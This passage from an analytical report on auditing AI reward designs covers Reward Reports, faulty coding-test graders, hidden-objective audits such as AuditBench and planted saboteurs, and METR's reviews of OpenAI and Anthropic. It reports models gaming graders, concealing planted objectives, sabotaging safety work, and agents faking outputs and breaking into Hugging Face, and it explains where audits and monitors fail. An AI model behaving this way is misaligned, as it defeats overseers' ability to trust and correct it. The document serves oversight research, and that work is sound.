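Here $v(t)$ is the speed of the traffic and $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. The last term deducts points for each self-driving car $i$ whose gap to the vehicle ahead, $h_i$, is less than $h_{\max}$, which is one second. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1.

These numbers are enough for a reviewer to start checking the reward. A car that follows half a second behind the one ahead lowers the reward by 0.05 points, and traffic that moves 1 metre per second too slowly lowers it by 1 point, so 20 such tailgaters carry the same penalty as that small loss of speed. Collisions have no penalty of their own, but they end the simulation early, so the controller loses the points it would have earned in the rest of the hour. Half an hour of free-flowing traffic that ends in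 a crash therefore scores $9{,}000 \times 25 = 225{,}000$ if steps last a fifth of a second, while an hour at a standstill scores zero at best. (The report gives the hour as 1,800 steps, but an hour of steps that long would contain 18,000.) Anyone who would rather sit in a jam than have a crash would rank these two outcomes the other way round, so this reward fails the same check as most of the driving rewards in the last section.

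The changelog shows how the system affects people the reward left out. Caltrans deploys the system on 1 January 2021 and agrees to meet the two cities about every six weeks. In February the engineers lengthen the stretch of road in the simulation from 500 to 800 metres, because the real system has performed worse than the simulated one. On 1 April Caltrans tells the cities that the controller is delaying diesel vehicles near the exit. The officials add diesel traffic to the metrics they watch but do not change the reward, because neither accidents nor drivers' complaints have increased. In May they note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and change nothing. In June the cities call an emergency meeting because residents of nearby Emeryville are complaining about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials look through the changelog, trace the problem to the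 controller, and set up a taskforce.

The changelog helped the officials find the cause quickly, but the warning had been in it for ten weeks. The triggers for a new report did not help much either, because Caltrans decides whether a shift in most of the metrics justifies one, and residents' complaints are not a trigger.

### Who judges, and who answers

Under the proposal, designers write the report and keep it up to date. Courts, regulators and other public bodies decide whether the objective suits the setting, and agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology guide the design criteria. The long-term aim is to certify systems for use in particular domains, with standardised Reward Reports as part of the procedure.

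Gilbert and colleagues match different risks with different branches of law, pairing reward hacking with liability. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its system causes, regardless of intent. Under negligence, a claimant has to show that the designer acted irresponsibly when it could have foreseen and prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can explain the system's behaviour. A Reward Report would make this easier because the designers would have listed the alternative rewards and their risks in advance. If they chose a dangerous reward despite listing a safer one, a court would have grounds to find them negligent.

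In the example report, one passage places the first record of the diesel problem in the February version, but the changelog places it in April. In a lawsuit over harm done in the weeks between, that discrepancy could decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

Responsibility can extend beyond the designer. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. The fault might lie with designers who failed to document the behaviour, city planners who approved the fleet despite documented risks, or managers who hid the documents. Gilbert and colleagues leave the answer to the courts, but if the planners were at fault, the body that approved the fleet would be accountable for its decision.

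The white paper also expresses the hope that in safety-critical fields the algorithm designer will become more like a civil engineer, an expert whose credentials are "worthy of certification by public authorities". Licensing would put a named designer's career at risk over a bad reward design, which could give that designer a reason to resist an employer who wanted one. But a licence would certify the designer's competence, not the objective, and a competent designer can still build the wrong thing when told to. The white paper does not specify who would examine designers or on what grounds they could lose their licence.

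### What designers might leave out

The link to liability gives designers a reason to write as little as possible. If a company records that it rejected a safer reward, and why, that record could be used against it in a lawsuit. A legal duty to keep the record, with penalties for gaps, would weaken that incentive, but an outsider would still struggle to prove that an unrecorded design had existed.

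Omissions also happen without any motive. The example report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, describes the reward as nine parts predicted rating to one part recent popularity, and notes that popularity played no role before version 4.0. The changelog entry for version 4.0 covers the rating stars, the film artwork and the sign-up process, but not the change to the reward.

Gilbert and colleagues partly answer this by letting outsiders contribute to the reports. They expect campaign groups, standards bodies and academics to add what designers miss, and observed behaviour that contradicts a report can be grounds for revising it. Outsiders can report effects they can see, such as lorries on a residential street, but not rewards the designers rejected or test results kept private.

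Gilbert and colleagues' report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, shows the limits of what outsiders can learn. Even with help from Meta's team, they left blank the section on how Meta measured the reward. They could not find out how often Meta would retrain the model or what would prompt retraining. The report lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the performance metrics, but its entry for the reward describes minimising safety risk, and a reader cannot tell how the two combine.

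### Whether anyone would judge

Even a complete and honest report would not establish that an objective is appropriate. The researchers agree, and describe the reports as a way to make review of objectives possible. The template asks what standards the system must meet and where they come from, but in two of the four examples, MovieLens and the game-playing system MuZero, the answer is "N/A". For the motorway exit, the standard is average traffic conditions before the system was introduced, which would not determine how much noise Emeryville should accept.

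Older documentation schemes give reason to worry that the review might never come. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) note that the environmental impact statements American law has required for major projects since 1970 were supposed to inform decisions but often became justifications for them. Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms relies heavily on yes-or-no questions, and they suspect it may work mainly as a rubber stamp. China makes companies describe their algorithms in short written answers, but outside scholars who examined part of the filing for the social network Weibo thought someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what it said.

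The American scheme did force officials to engage with critics by requiring agencies to respond to every public comment. For one project in 2020, they answered about 59,000. Mehta and colleagues would like to feed users' complaints into Reward Reports in a similar way, using standard benchmarks to help sort them. They concede that the current reports do not adequately track a system's performance over time. Their proposal would produce better evidence of harm, but someone would still have to decide what level of harm is acceptable.

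Agencies may also lack the skill to read a report. The white paper acknowledges that officials are often unaware of the technical choices in systems they buy, while vendors lack the expertise to judge how agencies use them. It suggests that institutions could use Reward Reports as a curriculum for learning to oversee machine learning. That is plausible for a reward with three terms, like the one for the motorway exit, but less so for a learned reward model, where even a perfect description of the training process may not reveal what the model rewards.

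### Adoption and current disclosure

No company or public agency appears to have adopted Reward Reports. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* (2023), the project was one of eight auditing projects to receive up to $50,000 each. On the project's website, the researchers advertise for interns and acknowledge that many questions remain about where the framework applies. Lambert teaches the framework in an online course. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, he writes that the burden of documentation falls on the public because the companies behind the most influential systems are largely unregulated.

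AI companies do publish system cards, which mainly describe a model's abilities and safety test results, and model specifications, which describe how the developer wants the model to behave. A company can publish both without revealing how it turned the desired behaviour into a score, how it weighted its aims, or which graders it tried and dropped. Some developers disclose more in research papers, as the Qwen-AgentWorld team did with its nine-to-one mix of scores.

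AI developers have generally been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large AI models out of 100, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The index covers many subjects besides training objectives, so it is only indirect evidence about reward designs. But *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that many companies still withhold even the size and architecture of their models, and a company that keeps those secret seems unlikely to volunteer its reward weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

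Outsiders still write many of the transparency reports on AI companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports for the index, and the index team prepared reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Voluntary disclosure may matter less in Europe, where the EU AI Act requires documentation of what a high-risk system is designed to optimise.

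## Auditing graders and hidden objectives in language models

Documents like Reward Reports describe what a designer meant to reward. To find out what training actually rewards, an outside auditor can examine the grader before training starts. The auditor can also examine the trained model, which may have learned an objective that nobody wrote down.

### Tests that reject correct work

Graders for coding tasks are the easiest to audit, because an auditor can run the tests and see what they accept. Rajan drew his 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs where the model sees the bug report but not the tests that score its patch. OpenAI built the set in 2024 as a cleaner version of an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

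That screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One test imports a new function by name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three faults.

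The fault rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than for the audited tasks, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is a minimum because it did not cover 362 of them. The selection also made the audit a poor way to find the opposite error, tests that accept bad work, because models rarely keep failing a task with lax tests.

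OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recite some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced the required parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

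OpenAI then audited the replacement. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. By then the best pass rate was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests may explain some of those passes. The engineers identified them as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

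OpenAI uses scores like these in deciding whether its models are safe to release, so a faulty grader can distort those decisions as well as model rankings. In both audits, OpenAI chose to judge the tests by whether they matched the written task. Anyone else could have done the same work because the tasks and tests are public, but leading companies keep most of the graders they use in training private.

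### What each error teaches

A faulty test in a benchmark produces a wrong score. The same test used as a reward also changes the model. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts a task several times and training compares each attempt with the group's average. In the simplest version, the credit for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and $\bar{r}$ is the average over the group. Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

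*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) gives a real example of a test that rejects correct work. The task asks for a warning when someone uses an outdated feature, without specifying the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, but only two used that sentence. The average reward was 0.25, so those two got a credit of +0.75 and the other six got −0.25. Four of the six had failed only on the wording. Training therefore discouraged four correct fixes and encouraged the model to guess a sentence it had never been shown.

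Suppose a task asks for a function that averages a film's ratings and returns zero when there are none, but no test covers a film without ratings. Of eight attempts, four are correct, three crash on an unrated film, and one gets the average wrong. Seven pass, so the average reward is 0.875. The three that crash get the same credit as the four correct ones, +0.125, so training gives the model no incentive to handle the empty case.

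If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers often drop tasks that their model never solves, which saves computing time. Zhang and colleagues found that this is a poor way to remove bad tests, because it removes the wrong ones. They audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks, by looking at the tests that fail before a bug is fixed and must pass afterward. Two AI models judged whether each requirement in these tests was fair. When either model suspected that a requirement was unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the bug report and ran the tests to see whether those fixes failed.

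Of the 2,001 tasks judged in this way, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. In a training sample of 512 tasks, such tests appeared in 74% of the tasks that the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The tasks it never solved hardly affected training. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts from which the model learned. A filter that drops unsolved tasks keeps all of these faulty tasks.

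Auditing the tasks slightly improved the model trained on them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model three times on the original sample and three times on an audited sample of the same size and difficulty. The models trained on audited tasks solved 62.6% of held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified and 56.2% from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 60.2% and 53.5% for those trained on the original sample. Dropping the unsolved tasks instead gave 61.3% and 51.4%. These results come from one model and one collection of tasks, but they give developers a self-interested reason to have their graders audited.

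Tests that accepted bad work were also common. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the audited tasks, 26.1% broke something else in the software, and the auditors could not reach a verdict on another 37.3%. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of these bad patches did not detectably change the trained model's scores. This is weak evidence that lax tests are harmless, because the benchmarks used to score the model are lax in the same way.

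What counts as "correct" is partly a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 cases without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 of them both agreed that the task had left the disputed detail open. An outside certifier would need a procedure for the other 12.

### When the model learns the grader's mistakes

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the kind of error usually matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors are the milder kind. If a grader accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, a correct answer earns on average

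$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

more than a wrong one. A perfect grader has $J = 1$. One that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$, so the model gets half the signal and learns more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, against 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula is only a rough guide.

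The formula fails when the model can learn to trigger the grader's error. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the grader wrongly accepted any answer with a superficial feature. The model learned to include the feature, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. Such an error may be rare at first because few early answers have the feature. An auditor who measured $\rho^+$ before training could therefore find a low error rate and approve the grader.

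Graders also catch fewer wrong answers as the models they grade get stronger. For one grader, the share caught fell from 68% to 17%. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both of a grader's error rates on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. Their evidence covers a narrow range of systems, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

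A faulty grader can also affect a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the one it scores. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways of cheating on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

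Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so an auditor who only chatted with it could have passed it. One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. What a model learns from a faulty grader therefore depends partly on the instructions that come with the task, and an auditor needs to read those as well as the tests.

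The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. The results do show that a bad coding test can cause harm beyond coding.

### Who checks the grader

Rajan tried to strengthen weak test suites by having a language model write more tests, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference fix. Even after a filter removed such tests, a language model acting as judge was wrong on 38% of the verdicts that could be checked by running the code. Rajan concludes that auditors should run the code wherever that can settle the question, as Zhang and colleagues also did.

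Outsiders can do much of this auditing without the developer's own tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents wrote tests from just a problem statement and one reference solution. Their tests came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests at catching submissions that the official tests had rejected. The study also found faulty programs among 20,375 that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. However, the agents needed a clear problem statement and a correct solution, which many tasks outside programming contests lack.

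Some researchers think reward hacking is a problem of institutional design that better tests alone will never solve. Designers cannot list every unwanted shortcut in advance, and a stronger model will find more of those they missed. These researchers think a developer should build something like a court system around the grader. A model given an impossible task could appeal, but it would have to provide evidence, such as proof that a required file is missing. The grader would keep a record of past exploits and write new tests in response. A separate grader with more resources would hear appeals and recheck some accepted work at random, with humans above it.

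The audits of coding tests give the idea some support. If more than half of the tasks in a training set can reject a correct answer, a model will often face a task on which honest work fails, and appealing would give it an alternative to guessing or cheating. Designers could also use appeals to find the tests that need repair. But the highest grader can be wrong too, and a model could learn to satisfy the whole system without doing what people want. An outside body could do the random checks, which would at least make it less likely that the grader and the model miss the same errors. It could also certify that the developer has such a system and uses it, but like other management certificates, this would not show whether the reward is right.

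### A planted objective and four teams

A model may end up with an objective that its developer never wrote down. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025 to see whether auditors could uncover such an objective. The researchers trained a model to look for and exploit flaws in reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human raters. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to act on most of these biases and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit some biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

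Four teams who did not know the model's hidden objective had up to three days to find it. Three of them could inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not.

The successful teams noticed odd behaviour in conversations and searched the training data for an explanation. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone. The autoencoders helped them connect the odd behaviour with the documents about biased reward models.

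The result is a good argument for giving auditors access, but only one team worked without it, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained written descriptions of the biases the model was exploiting. If an objective emerges from a badly chosen reward, there may be no such descriptions to find.

### Automated auditors

The experiment was hard to repeat, since a team that knows the hidden objective cannot audit the same model again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent with interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to settle on an early guess and stay with it. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success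 rate rose to 42%. The researchers warn that these figures may not carry over to other models, because they had used this one to develop the agents. A second kind of agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to read the many transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses 56 versions of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, cheating on impossible coding problems, and leaving exploitable weaknesses in reward functions that the model writes for other systems. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded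 if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues class it as a black-box tool because it doesn't examine the model's internals. But ordinary chat products don't let users do this, so even this kind of outside testing may need the developer's cooperation.

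Tools that looked inside the model helped less. They improved results on some of the easier models, but on models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did worse on average with these tools than with chat alone. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. In other cases, the agent misread good evidence or did not use a helpful tool.

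The teams with inside access did win the four-team experiment, but they had advantages that the AuditBench agent lacked. They could search the training data, and they were skilled humans with days to spend. A certifier would therefore need people who can interpret the evidence as well as the right to collect it.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on its tools. Averaged across tools, it found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from examples rather than from documents about it, and had been trained more strongly not to confess it. Nobody knows which group a flawed commercial model would resemble. Each planted behaviour also came from a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops over a long period.

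### The value of a human reader

Every AuditBench model has a hidden problem to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

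The agent's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Certification based on average scores would have passed two models that had said in some transcripts that they intended to sabotage the company.

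The test was easy in one important respect, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The researchers propose next testing concealment, subtler sabotage and models that recognise a test. Such models also complicate the outside reviews by METR, an independent evaluation group.

In all of these experiments, the developer's own researchers or close collaborators planted the flaw and decided what counted as finding it. That is a sensible way to test a method, but it leaves open what an auditor should do with an unexpected behaviour when people disagree about whether it is harmful.

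### Asking the model, with its weights in hand

A quicker approach is to have the model describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to an unfamiliar model built on the same base and ask it the same questions.

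An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts, about the same as the best black-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on an open copy of the model from the experiment with four teams. The model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, up from two without the adapter, but never the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models. This is the study's most important result for certifying an objective, because an auditor could list 16 biases, have the developer remove each one, and leave in place the objective that produced them.

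The adapters also produce false reports. In one test, they reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. The difference is a useful signal, especially as ten earlier methods had failed to identify the two models reliably, but a certifier could not fail a model on one such report.

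Newer versions have reduced some of these problems. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, created extra training examples by blending the weights of models with different behaviours, which raised the rate of correct self-reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each suspect model, using the data from which the model had learned its behaviour. These adapters detected all seven planted behaviours, including some that the earlier adapters missed, and produced about half as many false reports.

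All three methods need the model's weights. The first two work best on what changed between a base model and its later version, so the auditor also needs the right base model. Shenoy and colleagues got correct reports 8% to 10% of the time when the hidden behaviour was already in the base model, compared with 22% to 26% when it was introduced later. The third method also needs the training data. An outsider with only public access to a commercial model could not use any of them.

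### What an auditor could sign

An auditor can certify fairly specific claims about a grader. The certificate would list the tasks, the version of the tests, how often they pass wrong answers and fail correct ones, and the strength of the model the auditor used to attack the tests. It would expire when the tests change or a much stronger model trains on them. Unlike the sanity checks for driving rewards, which examine the objective itself, it would not assess whether the tasks are well chosen.

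For a trained model, finding a flaw is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw similar to those in AuditBench, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they detect 58% of such flaws, the chance that a model which passes still has one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest models, the chance that a model has a flaw after an audit finds none is 8.0%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. Both figures assume that the real flaw resembles the planted ones. There is no detection rate for kinds of flaws that nobody has thought to plant, and repeating the audit with the same tools would add little evidence about them.

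An honest certificate for a model would therefore describe the search for flaws. It could name the team and state how many days they spent with the weights, training data and graders, how often they find planted flaws, and that they found no flaws in this model. If the developer withheld the training data, the certificate should disclose that, because readers would otherwise assume a more thorough search than the auditor could make.

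## METR's outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has written some of the most detailed outside accounts of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it published an investigation of an incident at OpenAI, and in October it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk. The two reports show how much an outsider can learn from a company's private evidence and where the company's terms limit the work, though neither is a certificate.

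### What the agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning (the text a model writes to itself as it works).

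Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the report's findings under the same title. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a flaw in a program to get a secret string called a flag. Within four hours of starting to cooperate, they worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without doing the task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they set out to make their cheating look legitimate.

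About 1,200 agents shared ideas on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Some looked for ways to swap the program they had to attack for an easier one. Others set "tripwires" to report how the scorer worked, and recruited agents to trigger them by ending their own runs early. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked outputs so that it appeared to run one command while it ran another.

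The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. The investigators found that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents sought solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing infrastructure to share. They seldom seemed to intend to deceive people. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

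The grader audits in the last section would miss this kind of reward hacking. Measuring how often the scorer passed wrong answers and failed correct ones would not have predicted the break-in, because the agents were trying to get around a check they only imagined.

The evidence about motives is good but not conclusive. The investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to edit the original record of their transcripts, and the faked outputs were easy to spot. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse it. One of those models had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR reported that one AI analyst's account did not make clear that the misleading code change was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst's check suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound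 too worrying.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's plans to fix it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out.

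The investigators also could not question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This ruled out the most informative experiments. METR estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym could not be exploited in the intended way, and these impossible tasks may have encouraged the cheating. With access to the model, the investigators could have rerun it on only the solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated.

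The investigation therefore established the agents' motives but not how those motives arose, which one needs to know to judge a reward design. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents by tracing the agents' motives back to the conditions of their training and deployment.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000 at OpenAI's customer prices.

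Despite these limits, the investigation changed the public account of the incident. People had previously believed that only one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed.

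### Agreeing for a different reason

In the October review, METR assessed an argument instead of an incident. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic defends separate claims about what its models can do covertly, whether they are misaligned, and whether its safeguards would prevent the harm if they were.

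In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

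A simplified calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one ($c$), misaligned ($m$) and able to get past the safeguards ($s$), where each letter stands for the probability of that condition given the ones before it:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = c \times m \times s$$

A developer who thinks its model may well be capable but is almost certainly aligned might estimate the risk at $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. A reviewer who thinks the model is probably too weak to do much harm, but has little faith in its alignment, might reach the same estimate with $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.001$. If the developer then builds a model that is certainly capable, and nothing else changes, the developer's estimate rises to 0.002 and the reviewer's rises to 0.1, fifty times the developer's.

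Certifying the developer's reasoning would mean vouching for its method of showing that a model is aligned, which the developer could reuse on the next model. If a reviewer agrees with the developer only because its models have weak capabilities, however, that agreement lasts only until the models improve. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

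METR had drawn the same distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

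Someone who read only the verdict in either review would learn that METR agreed with Anthropic. But if certification required the company's evidence to establish its claim, a certifier applying the definitions in the first section would have had to refuse a certificate.

METR also had no independent standard to apply. Anthropic chose the claims in its Risk Report and sets the capability thresholds meant to give early warning of danger. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

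### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

Jurkovic and colleagues worked entirely from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider with only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

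Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to the company's comments before publication but changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for the research on speed. Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

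*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what redaction can hide. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two. It wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement could be accurate and still mislead readers about how close to two the company thought the speed-up was.

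Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to assess. But the reviewer with the best evidence may then be the least able to publish it, so readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement.

### When the model suspects a test

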